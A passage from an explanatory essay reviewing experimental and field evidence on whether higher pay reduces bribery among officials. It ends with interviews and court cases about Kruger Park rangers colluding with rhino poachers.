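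The standard wage in Ouagadougou was 5,000 CFA francs for half a day, about the normal rate for such work, and the bribe was 1,000. Armantier and Boly raised the wage to 7,000 for one group and the bribe to 2,000 for another. They told a third group that they would re-mark five of each person's papers and fine anyone whose marking was inaccurate. The Montreal groups had the same conditions, with amounts set in proportion.

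| Condition | Took the bribe, Montreal | Took the bribe, Ouagadougou | Took it and passed the paper, Ouagadougou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67% | 48% | 24% |
| Wage 40% higher | 48% | 37% | 28% |
| Bribe doubled | 66% | 69% | 44% |
| Checks on marking | 66% | 41% | 11% |

Fewer people took the bribe at the higher wage, but those who did were more likely to pass the briber's paper. In Ouagadougou, the two changes roughly cancelled out, with 9 of 37 markers taking the money and passing the paper at the standard wage and 11 of 40 doing so at the higher one. In a later paper on the field experiment, *A controlled field experiment on corruption* (2011), the two researchers therefore call the effect of higher wages ambiguous. Some of these passes may have been careless rather than corrupt, since about a quarter of those who refused the standard bribe also passed the paper.

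Even the drop in acceptance is based on few people. In Ouagadougou, 15 of the 40 better-paid markers took the bribe, whereas about 19 would have done so at the standard group's rate. The effect is statistically significant only in a model that combines both cities and adjusts for factors such as age, religious observance and marking skill.

### Fear of loss or fair treatment

Fear of loss, at least as economic models calculate it, explains little of van Veldhuizen's result. A low-wage official had a 0.3% chance of losing 943 points, so the smallest bribe worth taking was about 3 points. For a high-wage official, it was about 4. The wage should therefore have changed decisions only about bribes of 3 or 4 points, which made up just 5% of offers. Officials were also no more likely to refuse small bribes than large ones.

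The officials' questionnaire answers suggest a moral explanation instead. On a scale from 1 to 7, high-wage officials rated the importance of the charity's payoff in their decision at 4.95, compared with 3.15 among low-wage officials. Officials who already earned more than the briber may have found it harder to justify taking money from a good cause.

Yet higher wages seemed to have their full effect only with some monitoring. Van Veldhuizen repeated the experiment with 84 new participants and no risk of disqualification. From round 11 onwards, low-wage officials accepted 97% of bribes and high-wage officials 79%, so the gap shrank from 53 percentage points to 18. The gap in corrupt actions almost vanished, and high-wage officials no longer gave the charity more weight. The gap in acceptance may have narrowed partly because low-wage officials had little room to become more corrupt, but that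 does not explain why acceptance among high-wage officials doubled. Van Veldhuizen suggests that even a tiny risk of punishment signals that taking bribes is wrong.

Abbink (2002), in *Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption*, tested fairness more directly by holding the official's pay constant and varying the victims' pay. Each session at the University of Bonn had 12 "workers", who evaluated transcripts for a research project while six pairs played the bribery game for 30 rounds. A corrupt action cost every worker 4 points. The workers' basic pay was equivalent to 30 points a round in some sessions, less than the official earned, and 90 in others, far more than the official earned. If relative pay affected officials' consciences, they should have been more reluctant to harm the poorer workers.

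Officials chose the corrupt action about equally often whether the workers were poor (34% of rounds) or rich (36%). Bribers, who unlike the officials did not know what the workers earned, offered almost the same amounts in both conditions. The size of the bribes within a pair did predict corruption, which suggests that officials felt more obligation to the person paying them than to the people they harmed. But there were only 12 pairs in each condition, and individual officials ranged from never choosing the corrupt action to choosing it 97% of the time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

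Van Veldhuizen thinks the two results differ because officials compare themselves with the briber, whom they deal with directly, rather than with a third party. This is plausible, but the high wage in his experiment changed both how officials' income compared with the briber's and their absolute income, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. If the comparison with the briber matters, rather than absolute income, a raise might do little to deter a ranger who would still be much poorer than the syndicate's boss.

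Schulze and Frank found no sign that higher pay reduces bribe-taking by making people feel fairly treated. They asked audiences at a German student film club to imagine that a 200-mark note belonging to the club had fallen down a drainpipe, and to mark on a form which plumber should retrieve it. The options ranged from a plumber who charged 20 marks and offered the chooser nothing to one who charged 200 and offered a kickback of 144. After the film, the experimenters drew one form at random and paid real money according to the choice on it. On about half of the forms, they promised an extra 40 marks whichever plumber the person chose.

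With no risk of detection, the extra fixed payment of 40 marks made no significant difference to the kickbacks people chose. At a second film showing, a die roll determined whether a corrupt chooser was caught and lost both the kickback and the 40 marks. The risk of being caught rose from zero for the smallest kickback to 67% for the largest. The kickback with the highest average payout was 112 marks without the fixed payment and 80 marks with it. People with the fixed payment tended to choose smaller kickbacks, which is consistent with fear of loss. However, the effect fell just short of statistical significance and did not differ significantly from the effect without detection.

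Montreal markers in the standard and high-wage groups faced no risk for taking the bribe, yet 67% took it at the standard wage and 48% at the higher one. If that difference is real, fear of loss cannot explain it. Boly (2012), in *On the External Validity of Corruption Lab Experiments*, concludes from earlier work that higher wages may curb corruption only when an employer visibly chooses to pay them, which would make the wage a kind of gift. But the wages in Van Veldhuizen's experiment were not gifts of this sort, and they had a large effect. On balance, the experiments support combining good pay with some monitoring more than they support relying on gratitude alone.

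### Monitoring and honesty

In Schulze and Frank's experiment, 9.4% of participants chose the plumber who paid no kickback when there was no risk of detection. Only 0.9% did when a die determined whether bribe-takers were caught, even though honesty carried no risk in either case. The risk of detection did deter some people from choosing the largest kickback, and the share who chose it fell from 28.8% to 12.6%. But the average kickback rose slightly, from 87.9 to 91.4 marks, because people moved towards the kickbacks with the highest expected payout. Nearly two-thirds of those who faced detection chose one of the top two.

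Schulze and Frank argue that monitoring shows people that nobody trusts them. NYU's *If you want to contain corruption promote intrinsic motivation* (2023) adds that strict controls may make staff think corruption is widespread. Either could happen in a real workplace, but the plumber experiment may show something narrower, because its second form printed the odds beside each kickback, which could have made a moral choice look like a bet. The fall in honesty also rests on small numbers, about 15 honest people out of 160 in one audience and two out of 230 in another, and the audiences had come to see different films.

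In Amsterdam, by contrast, monitoring led high-wage officials to accept about half as many bribes and care more about the charity. The penalty there was unlikely but severe, and the risk was the same for every bribe, so officials had no best gamble to calculate. Abbink and colleagues also found that a threat of disqualification reduced corruption, although players typically underestimated the risk. In Amsterdam, the risk of disqualification was only 0.3% for a bribe in a single round, but it would have added up to 7% for an official who took a bribe in all 25 rounds.

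The checks in Ouagadougou were for bad marking, not bribes, and had no significant effect on how many people took the money. In the monitored group, 5 of the 44 markers took it and passed the paper, compared with 9 of 37 in the standard group, but the statistical analysis found a clear response to monitoring only among women. Bribe-takers who expected checks marked the remaining nine papers more accurately. Checking the work can therefore limit what a bribe buys without revealing who took one. The 2011 paper leaves open whether more intense monitoring would also crowd out honesty.

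### What the games leave out

The stakes in these games are tiny. The average offer to a high-wage official in Amsterdam was 9.6 points, or about 10 cents. The risk of disqualification accounts for about 4 points of the reservation bribe, so refusing such an offer implies a moral cost of only 5 or 6 cents. That refusal is almost no evidence of what the same person would do if offered a year's salary. The plumber's kickbacks were larger, but each person had less than a 1% chance of being the one whose form counted.

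The bribes in the experiments are also small relative to pay. The usual bribe in Ouagadougou was a fifth of a half-day's wage, whereas a rhino horn or a trained AI model is worth far more relative to its guards' pay. Doubling the bribe in Ouagadougou raised acceptance by 21 percentage points, about twice as much as the higher wage lowered it. Nobody knows how much further acceptance would rise with larger bribes. Real pay rises, such as the one the World Bank describes for Ghana's police, affect people's livelihoods rather than offering them small sums, but evidence from them doesn't cover the largest bribes either.

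Participants in these games face no pressure from loan sharks and no threats to their families. A participant playing an official can refuse a bribe and go home, and the worst possible outcome is leaving with only the fee for turning up. The games therefore provide little evidence about extortion, or about debts that make a guard desperate.

Random assignment lets experimenters say that pay caused a difference, but it excludes any effect pay has on who applies for the job. *Wage Cuts Social Distributional Preferences and Political Corruption* notes that good salaries may attract more honest applicants, and Armantier and Boly point out that corruptible people may seek out posts where they can collect bribes. Experience may also matter. Boly cites a study in which Indonesian public servants were less willing to engage in corruption than Indonesian students playing the same game. The presence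 of researchers does not seem to be a serious problem, since Armantier and Boly found nearly identical levels of corruption in Ouagadougou whether or not people knew they were in an experiment.

The briber in these games also cannot approach several officials. If each high-wage official in Amsterdam had an independent 38% chance of accepting a bribe, a briber who could approach five of them would find at least one who accepted about 91% of the time, the same success rate as with a single low-wage official.

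## What happened when real pay changed

Real pay changes are hard to study because researchers have to estimate what the officials would have done at the old pay. If police officers take larger bribes after a raise, the reason could be inflation or heavier traffic. Researchers therefore compare them with people in similar jobs whose pay stayed the same. If police bribes rise by 30 cents and customs officers' bribes by 10, researchers attribute the 20-cent difference to the raise. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups' bribes would have changed by the same amount without the raise.

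### Ghana's police

In July 2010, Ghana doubled the pay of its police, who had long been its worst-paid public workers, partly in the hope of reducing bribery on the roads. Neither other Ghanaian officials nor the police in neighbouring countries got a comparable raise. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang studied how the raise affected truck drivers on the nearly 1,000 km road between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou in Burkina Faso. From 2006 to 2012, an American aid project asked drivers to record how long officials held them at each stop and how much they paid. The data cover more than 2,100 trips and 45,000 stops. The project enrolled only drivers whose papers were in order, so officials had little excuse for demanding money.

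After the raise, the police spent 1.6 minutes (19%) longer on each stop, relative to customs officers on the same Ghanaian roads. They also took about 120 CFA francs (25 cents) more in bribes per stop, an increase of roughly a quarter. When Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang added officials in Burkina Faso to the comparison, the estimated increase in bribes was about a third. The police let 19% of trucks go without paying, up from 10% before the raise, but they also stopped each truck more often. Drivers therefore paid about the same number of bribes per trip and more money in total.

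Police bribes had already been rising relative to customs bribes since 2008, and customs bribes fell after July 2010, so police pay may not explain all of the gap. But Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang found no effect when they tested an imaginary raise dated July 2009, and their results held when they used only data from July 2009 to December 2011. They add that even if the increase merely continued an earlier trend, the raise still failed to reduce bribes. The evidence that doubling pay did not reduce bribery is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

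Weak punishment is one likely reason the pay raise failed, since the government didn't increase enforcement to match. That would explain why bribes didn't fall, but not why they rose.

To explain the increase, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that officers aim for a certain total income, including bribes, and that the raise increased this target by more than it increased their salaries. They credit the idea to a taxi driver in Accra named Kofi, who told them that the raise had made policemen more important people, who then needed the incomes that important people have. A higher target would fit the longer arguments and the larger bribes. However, they had no data on what officers thought they should earn. They inferred the higher target from the larger bribes, so the bribes aren't independent evidence for it.

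Another possibility is that relatives asked for more money once they knew an officer was better paid. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang doubt that this was the main cause. They expect family pressure to matter most when money is easy to extort, such as when a driver lacks the right documents, and every driver in the sample had them. This test is weak because an officer whose cousin needs school fees can press any driver for money, and the police collected money at most stops even from these drivers. Data on how much officers gave their relatives before and after the raise would be more informative.

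The reform also promised better promotion prospects, which might have encouraged bribe-taking if officers were promoted for the money they collected. But the promised changes had apparently not happened yet. Officers who took bribes to win promotion would presumably have taken fewer as the promotions failed to arrive, and the data show no such decline.

Some of the pattern could reflect deterrence. A raise gives an officer who risks dismissal more to lose, so the smallest bribe he will accept goes up. He might wave through a driver who would pay only one cedi and hold out for two from the next. After the raise, one-cedi bribes became less common, while free passage and two-cedi bribes became more common. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang mention anecdotes of drivers with proper papers getting corrupt officers fired, so the risk was probably not zero. But fear of dismissal doesn't explain why the police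 stopped more trucks. Perhaps the raise made some officers more cautious and others greedier.

The Ghanaian officers demanded about a dollar at a time from people who owed them nothing. A guard whom a thief approaches must decide instead whether to sell something once for a large sum. The Ghanaian results are a good reason not to rely on a raise without enforcement, but weak evidence that better pay would make such a guard easier to bribe.

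### Hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires

In the mid-1990s, each of the 33 public hospitals run by the city of Buenos Aires bought its own supplies. A purchasing manager could overpay a supplier and share the excess. In 1996, the city's health authority began collecting and circulating the prices that hospitals paid. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) found that prices for basic, standardised supplies fell by 15% in the first nine months. They then rose, but stayed 10% below their starting level.

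The researchers compared managers with larger and smaller job premiums as the monitoring changed, without raising anyone's pay for the study. The average manager earned $1,295 a month, about $375 more than someone of the same age and experience could expect elsewhere, according to *Pay for honesty?* (2008), a briefing from the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4. The first analysis found no relationship between the premium and the prices a hospital paid. A follow-up separated periods of different audit intensity and found that higher pay reduced corruption when auditing was moderate.

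The reservation bribe shows why pay might matter only when monitoring is moderate. Suppose two managers can each make $5,000 from a crooked purchase and keep it even if caught, but one would lose $10,000 if caught and the other $40,000.

| Detection probability | Reservation bribe, $10,000 to lose | Reservation bribe, $40,000 to lose | Who takes the $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $400 | Both |
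| 20% | $2,000 | $8,000 | Only the manager with less to lose |
| 60% | $6,000 | $24,000 | Neither |

The managers' behaviour depended on how likely they thought detection was, and they seem to have overestimated this at first. The city was collecting prices that exposed large overpayments, but during that time no purchasing manager lost their job or even faced an investigation. According to U4's *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption*, the rebound came when staff had got used to reporting and noticed that no one faced any consequences. If managers eventually concluded that they were completely safe, the effect of pay should have disappeared again, but the price data stop at the end of 1997.

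High prices can also result from carelessness, and managers may have learned from the circulated figures where to buy more cheaply. U4 counters that better information should have made prices converge, but both the average price and the range of prices increased in the last five months. This makes corruption the more likely explanation, although a lazy manager might also stop looking for lower prices once nobody seems to care.

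In Venezuela, hospitals that paid their purchasing managers more also paid more for medical supplies. Staff estimated that graft had a 31% chance of being detected, compared with 72% for unexcused absence, and 40% of hospitals had never investigated possible graft. U4 reports that the researchers suspected some hospital directors and purchasing managers of working together. If so, the high salaries may have been another way of taking money from the hospital. A high salary deters corruption only if the person who sets it would dismiss a corrupt employee, and a director who shares in the proceeds has no reason to do so.

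### Pay cuts and unfair pay

Romania's government unexpectedly cut public-sector pay by 25% in 2010. In *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption*, Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2012) studied the effect on cheating in a national school-leaving exam, using private schools as the comparison group. The pass rate in public schools rose relative to private schools, according to a summary by World Bank economists Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2021) in *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*. Borcan and colleagues attributed the change to increased corruption among public school teachers, since a pay cut was unlikely to have improved teaching.

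The inference is reasonable, but pass rates measure bribery only indirectly. The economic crisis behind the cut could also have affected public and private school pupils differently. Cornell and Sundell (2020), in *Money matters*, therefore describe the results only as indications that corruption might have increased.

Because the data end in 2010, most of the teachers were probably the same before and after the cut, so a change in who became a teacher can't explain much of the effect. The reason existing teachers would have changed their behaviour is less clear. They had less to lose from dismissal, and they may also have needed the money or felt cheated by the state.

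A factory study provides better evidence about resentment. In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), the psychologist Jerald Greenberg compared three plants owned by one American manufacturer. The company temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants and left it unchanged at the third. Managers explained the cut thoroughly and expressed regret at one plant, but only announced it briefly at the other. Theft rose at both plants during the cut, but less where managers had explained it, and fell again when normal pay returned.

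The pay cut was the same size at both plants, so neither financial need nor a smaller job premium obviously explains the difference in theft. How fairly the workers thought the company had treated them is a better explanation. The main weakness is that only one plant received each treatment, so a local difference, such as a bad supervisor, could have produced some of the gap. Stealing from an employer who has just cut your pay is also revenge as well as income, so it isn't clear that the same workers would have helped an outside thief.

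In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?* (2012), Chen and Sandino studied pay relative to other employers at American convenience stores. Stores that paid more than their competitors lost less stock and cash to employee theft, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in staff, monitoring and neighbourhood. Co-workers were also less likely to steal stock together where relative pay was higher, which matters for any asset that a thief needs several insiders to reach. But pay was not randomly assigned. A well-run store might both pay more and keep better track of its stock, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

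Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues consider the evidence on pay cuts more conclusive than the evidence on raises. That may be because people resent a cut more than they appreciate a raise of the same size. If so, an employer can't assume that a 15% raise would reduce theft by as much as a 15% cut increases it. However, very few studies look at cuts, and the other example Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues give, from Ukraine, is a long-standing gap between public and private pay, not a cut.

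### Comparisons between countries

Cross-country studies cover many more officials, but in much less detail. Van Rijckeghem and Weder estimated that paying public employees twice the average private-sector wage is associated with a half-point reduction in corruption on a scale from 0 to 6. In *Do Higher Government Wages Reduce Corruption?*, Le, de Haan and Dietzenbacher (2013) also found less corruption where governments paid more, especially in low-income countries. But the effect can be too small to make pay rises a practical remedy. An and Kweon calculated that the average country outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have to raise public pay tenfold to bring corruption down to OECD levels.

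Cornell and Sundell compared two meanings of "poorly paid". Corruption was lower in countries where public employees earned more relative to the average wage. They found weaker support for the idea that corruption increases when pay falls below what people need to live on. If that is right, raising the lowest salaries to subsistence level won't remove most of the temptation.

Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that, on average, the level of public pay had no significant effect on corruption. Higher pay seemed to reduce corruption in countries where public-sector pay was fairly equal and increase it where pay was very unequal. Perhaps raises in unequal systems go mainly to senior officials and leave everyone else feeling worse treated, but country averages cannot show whether this happens.

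These studies can't establish that pay affects corruption, because corruption also affects pay. A government that loses much of its revenue to theft may be unable to afford good salaries. A government may also keep salaries low on purpose so that officials depend on corrupt income, as President Soeharto's regime reportedly did in Indonesia. In either case, corrupt countries would have badly paid officials even if pay had no effect on honesty.

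Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues try to solve this problem with an instrument, a variable that shifts public pay relative to private pay but has no other connection with corruption. They use the share of private-sector workers who have contracts. But a country where most private workers have contracts may also enforce its laws better in general, which would reduce corruption whatever officials earn.

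Most cross-country studies also measure how corrupt people think a country is, and a wave of prosecutions can make a government look more corrupt while its officials are becoming more careful. National pay averages create further errors because they combine customs officers, who have many chances to take bribes, with archivists, who have few.

### Hong Kong's government departments

*Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) avoids several of these problems by comparing departments within one city. Hong Kong set up an independent anti-corruption commission in 1974, after Peter Godber, a senior police officer facing arrest, escaped to London. Investigators had found bank deposits worth five times his total earnings from 20 years of service in Hong Kong. The commission's records from 1974 to 2019 include 41,540 complaints, 2,196 prosecutions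 and 933 convictions across 90 departments and public bodies.

All the departments had the same laws, courts and investigators, so differences in enforcement between places can't explain the results. The researchers adjusted for differences in opportunity by counting how often the commission had reviewed a department's procedures. They also compared convictions with pay from about three years earlier, because most cases took roughly that long to reach court.

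A 10% pay rise was followed by about 2% fewer prosecutions, 10–18% fewer convictions and a 4–5% reduction in the total value of bribes. This is some of the strongest evidence for higher pay, but the large number of complaints may hide its weaknesses. Departments averaged only about one conviction every three years, and percentage changes in such small counts are erratic. It is also odd that convictions fell so much more than prosecutions. This may be because better-paid defendants can afford better lawyers.

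A bigger concern is that Bris and colleagues measured pay by dividing each department's total pay bill by its number of staff. Hong Kong sets civil-service pay largely by surveying private employers, so a general raise does little to increase the job premium. Some of the differences between departments may therefore come from changes in staffing. If a department replaces ten clerks who deal with the public with five engineers who don't, average pay rises and bribery probably falls, even though nobody got a raise. Adjusting for the number of staff and the opportunities for corruption may not fully remove this problem.

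The link between pay and corruption changed over time. When Bris and colleagues repeated the analysis on successive 15-year periods, they found more corruption in better-paid departments in many of the periods between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. They attribute this to Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. The law didn't change, and the number of anti-corruption investigators per 1,000 civil servants rose from about four to six. But between 1993 and 2000, the share of the public who thought the commission's work was effective dropped by almost 20 percentage points. If officials shared these doubts, they may have thought they could take bribes and still keep their salaries.

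That would fit the evidence from Buenos Aires, where managers also seem to have responded to the punishment they expected. But 15-year periods are too long to link the change firmly to 1997, and public confidence is only a rough measure of what corrupt officials feared.

### Mayors in Europe

Many European countries pay mayors according to the population of their towns, so a town with 5,001 inhabitants might pay its mayor noticeably more than a similar town with 4,999. In *Revisiting the Link between Politicians' Salaries and Corruption*, Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani (2026) used 97 such thresholds in 11 countries, along with data on 2.4 million public contracts. Crossing a threshold raised a mayor's pay by an average of about 15%, from €2,650 to €3,050 a month.

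The researchers scored each contract from 0 to 1 on warning signs of corruption, such as a single bidder or an unusually short deadline. At the 25 thresholds where pay was the only policy that changed, the average score fell from about 0.12 to 0.04, but this estimate is based on only 165 towns. Across all 97 thresholds, the score fell by about 5%, but many of those thresholds also changed other things, such as the size of the town council or its grants from central government.

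Romania moved some of its thresholds in 2018, which allowed a further check. Before the reform, contracts in towns just above a new threshold looked no different from those in towns just below it, but afterwards they looked clearly less risky. This makes it less likely that a permanent difference between slightly larger and slightly smaller towns explains the results.

Higher pay could work by attracting more honest candidates or by giving existing mayors more to lose. Klasnja and colleagues tentatively favour the first explanation because in Italy and Portugal, which have term limits, pay seemed to make a similar difference whether or not a mayor could stand for re-election. But a mayor in a final term can still lose the rest of that term's pay if convicted, so the comparison doesn't rule out the second explanation.

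Pulejo and Querubín (2025), in *Plata y Plomo*, reached the opposite conclusion about Italian politicians. They found that better pay improved transparency and competition in public contracts by changing the behaviour of people already in office, and that the effects faded after three years. If better pay works through recruitment, it will do little about the staff an employer already has, but if it works by changing their behaviour, it should help quickly, though the benefit may not last.

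Higher pay also made Italian politicians more likely to be attacked by criminal groups. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association concludes that these groups shifted from bribery to violence and that anti-corruption policy must also protect officials. The same could happen to guards. If a raise pushes the smallest bribe a ranger would accept above the most a syndicate would offer, the syndicate may threaten the ranger's family instead.

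### When higher pay reduced corruption

Higher pay seems to have reduced corruption most reliably where officials thought they might be caught and punished. It reduced corruption in Buenos Aires under moderate auditing, and in Hong Kong except when public confidence in enforcement was weak. Higher pay did not reduce corruption in Ghana, where enforcement did not rise with pay, or in Venezuela's hospitals, where punishment was rare. Mishra and colleagues found no effect on tariff evasion from India's 1997 pay rise for customs officers. Georgia's police became less corrupt after large pay rises, but the government was reforming the whole police system at the time, so the raises may explain only part of the improvement.

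Independent evidence suggests that officials take future losses into account. In the Indian employment programme that Olken describes, officials could steal more when the government raised the workers' wages. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, estimate that the prospect of stealing in future reduced the effect of the wage increase on total theft by about 64%. The officials stood to lose illicit income, since their own salaries had not changed. To use this motive, an employer has to make staff afraid of losing their salaries.

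How pay compares with pay in other jobs also seems to matter. This relative pay predicted honesty in Chen and Sandino's stores and in Cornell and Sundell's countries. A raise that every competing employer matches doesn't change how much more the job pays than the alternatives. Greenberg's factory results suggest that the explanation for a pay decision can matter as well as the amount, at least when the news is bad.

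Finally, the gains from corruption in these studies were mostly modest, and none tested how people respond to an offer worth many years' pay. At the average European threshold, a mayor's pay rose by €400 a month, or €24,000 over a five-year term. If the chance of detection is 10%, that raise adds €2,400 to the mayor's reservation bribe, which might be enough to deter a small kickback. By the same calculation, if fear of losing pay were the only deterrent, it would take a raise of about €167,000 a month to deter an offer €1 million above the mayor's original reservation bribe.

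## Surveys, interviews and court cases on rangers who help poachers

Poaching syndicates offer rangers more than they earn in a year, according to Ken Maggs, a former head ranger of Kruger National Park quoted in *How rhino protectors in South Africa have become a major threat* (Keir, 2021). Nobody has run an experiment on such offers, so the evidence comes from interviews, bank records, court cases and questionnaires.

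### Ranger pay and the price of a horn

Keir put the usual pay of Kruger's field rangers in 2021 at $21–28 a day, or about R300–400 at the time. In June 2026, SANParks' *EPWP Programme Employment Opportunity* offered armed monitors in Kruger R311 a day for duties that included guarding teams of workers. Permanent rangers get more than cash. SANParks' *1X Field Ranger*, an August 2026 vacancy at another park, came with allowances and housing. Rangers in other countries also report low pay. In the International Ranger Federation's worldwide survey, more than a third of rangers said their wages did not cover their basic needs.

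The price of a horn depends on who sells it and who buys it. Rademeyer reports that in early 2012 undercover police sold two horns to a suspected syndicate boss near Kruger for R346,000, and then four more for R370,000. He also cites 2022 figures from the Wildlife Justice Commission for what consumers in China and Vietnam would pay.

| Item | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kruger field ranger, per day | about R300–400 | 2021 |
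| Armed monitor in Kruger, per day | R311 | 2026 |
| First payment to a ranger for information | R25,000 | late 2022 |
| One horn, sold to a suspected syndicate boss | R92,500–173,000 | 2012 |
| One horn, prosecutors' valuation | about R259,000 | 2025 |
| One kilogram of horn, consumer price in Asia | $17,545–20,881 | 2022 |

The first payment of R25,000 equalled 60 to 85 days of a field ranger's pay, but only about a tenth of what prosecutors thought one horn was worth. Kenyan figures from 2013 had a similar ratio. WFDD reported that a poacher could then clear $40,000 or more for a horn, while a ranger reportedly earned $3,500 for a phone call. Those prices are out of date, and the similarity may be a coincidence. But if thieves typically pay insiders a small part of what they could afford, a modest rise in the smallest bribe an insider will accept would reduce the thieves' profit without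 stopping the theft.

Rhino poachers also need insiders more than elephant poachers do. A conservationist told WFDD that a rhino poacher had about half an hour to kill the animal and get away with the horn, whereas an elephant poacher had a couple of days. Elephant poachers also had less money for bribes, because a tusk earned them perhaps $600.

The armed monitors in Kruger have unusually little pay to lose. Applicants needed firearms training, a basic ranger course and a year's experience of ranger duties, but the contract ended on 31 March 2027. Nine months of full-time work at R311 a day comes to about R61,000. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss of pay would be only about R6,000, even if a dismissed monitor could find no other work. That is less than a quarter of that first payment, so any further deterrence would have to come from fear of prison or from conscience.

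### How syndicates recruit rangers

Ngwenya interviewed four people about collusion in Kruger for a story that Daily Maverick (2025) also ran: a mid-level manager, a former ranger, a former trainer of rangers and a serving ranger. According to the manager, syndicates study rangers' social media and follow their movements before approaching them, perhaps over a beer at a football match. If a ranger refuses, his wife may get a phone call or his brother may find his goats slaughtered. Recruiters also use sex workers in taverns to compromise rangers, and then blackmail them. One ranger turned down a plastic bag of cash for his battered car, and the syndicate followed him for days.

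The manager said that after the first bribe, one thing leads to another. Groenewald's *Poaching syndicates target Kruger rangers* describes a method that works even on rangers who have never agreed to anything. The syndicate finds out a ranger's bank details, pays money into the account and then asks for information. If the ranger refuses, the syndicate threatens to use the deposits against him.

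An honest ranger normally loses nothing by refusing to help, but the threat of exposure makes refusing risky. The ranger in the earlier example has $44,000 to lose and a 10% chance of being caught if he helps, so helping costs him $4,400 on average. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that the syndicate will expose him for refusing, then refusing costs him $13,200 on average, and he would be better off helping for nothing. Doubling his job premium raises the two costs to $6,800 and $20,400, which makes the blackmail more effective. Higher pay could therefore help rangers who have never taken a bribe stay honest, but make it harder for those who have taken one to stop. The threat may often be a bluff, since a syndicate that exposes its informant loses him. Rademeyer suggests possible amnesties for minor offenders who cooperate with investigators, which would give a ranger in this position a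 way out.

Family ties can influence rangers even when nobody threatens them. About 87% of Kruger's rangers and their families live in the villages and small towns around the park, according to Rademeyer. The trainer, Hendrick Sithembiso, told Ngwenya that a ranger may chase and catch a poacher who turns out to be a relative. Sithembiso wants rangers to work away from their home communities. That would reduce such conflicts, but families who stayed behind would be no safer from the syndicates.

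Rangers have reason to take the threats seriously. In July 2022, Anton Mzimba, head ranger of the neighbouring Timbavati reserve, was shot dead outside his home after receiving several death threats. He had a reputation for being incorruptible. Kruger's head ranger, Cathy Dreyer, told Rademeyer that the families of many of the rangers who got involved in poaching or corruption had been threatened.

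Ngwenya's interviewees still mainly blamed money. The former ranger said that corruption was "always about money", and the manager blamed low salaries and debt. Kruger's spokesperson replied that nobody is ever happy with their salary, that rangers earn competitive wages and that the budget is limited. Both could be right, since a wage can be competitive for the area and still too low to live on. The park's management has also treated pay as part of the problem. In 2022 it was reviewing what each rank should earn, and the integrity plan it drew up in 2023 covers pay and promotion.

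The serving ranger blamed character instead. He said syndicates look for colleagues with "weak minds", while honest rangers put up with the same harsh conditions. Low pay alone can't explain why one ranger takes a bribe and another on the same wage refuses, but differences in debts and family pressure might.

All four people were describing what others had done, so their accounts of motive are second-hand, and some of their stories may be too. A senior ranger told Keir that a recruiter might offer tyres to a ranger who needed them, and an investigator in Rademeyer's study gave the same example. Tyres may be a common bribe, or both people may have been repeating a story that is well known in the park.

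### How many staff are involved

The estimate that up to 40% of Kruger's law-enforcement staff are corrupt is based on what people inside the park fear, and it counts staff who steal fuel as well as those who help poachers. Rademeyer himself said there were no reliable figures, according to The Citizen's *Crime takes over in Kruger National Park*. The 70% figure is also a guess, and it includes staff who only pass on information or hide weapons.

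The count of at least 50 staff comes from tracing syndicates' payments. The auditing firm KPMG and the Hawks, a police unit that investigates serious crime, concentrated on the zone where most of the rhinos live, so they may have missed people elsewhere. Rademeyer got the number from a confidential source and checked it with two other people. The Institute for Security Studies' *Organised crime and corruption fuel Kruger Park rhino poaching* repeats the number, but this is not independent confirmation because the institute runs the programme that published Rademeyer's study.

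Kruger has about 600 staff in enforcement posts, so if 40% were corrupt, that would be about 240 people. The 50 staff in the financial investigation would make up about 8% of that group if they all held enforcement posts, but some of them probably did other jobs.

Estimates for single sections are higher. Rademeyer reports that 14 of the 20 rangers in one southern section had links to poaching networks, and a veteran ranger told Keir that he could trust as few as five of the roughly 20 rangers in his section. Both accounts may describe the same section. People are more likely to mention the worst section than a typical one, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole park.

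Any estimate of the chance of being caught depends on how many staff were corrupt. Dreyer told Keir that the park had dismissed 42 staff over alleged involvement in rhino poaching between 2009 and 2021, or about 3.5 a year. Each corrupt employee's chance of dismissal in a given year was therefore roughly 7% if 50 staff were corrupt at any time, and about 1.5% if 240 were. The chance per bribe would be lower for anyone who took several bribes a year. For someone with $44,000 to lose, the expected loss is about $3,100 a year at a 7% risk and $660 at 1.5%. So if the insiders' guesses are right, fear of dismissal can't have deterred staff much.

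The harm may depend more on which insiders are corrupt than on how many. In April 2022, the Hawks arrested two veteran rangers from the Stolsnek section, and the park recorded no poaching incidents there for the next 65 days. The syndicates may have relied heavily on those two, or the arrests may have frightened everyone else. Nobody has compared Stolsnek with similar sections over the same period, so some of the lull may have been chance.

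### Convictions and delays

The two Stolsnek rangers, aged 60 and 56, faced charges of corruption, money laundering and fraud. Investigators said that dozens of payments over five years, worth hundreds of thousands of rand or more, had gone into accounts linked to the men's relatives, some into an account in the name of a two-month-old baby. The case had not come to trial when Rademeyer described it. If the allegations are true, the men's ages fit the prediction that a salary deters corruption less as retirement approaches, although the payments apparently began when both had years of work left.

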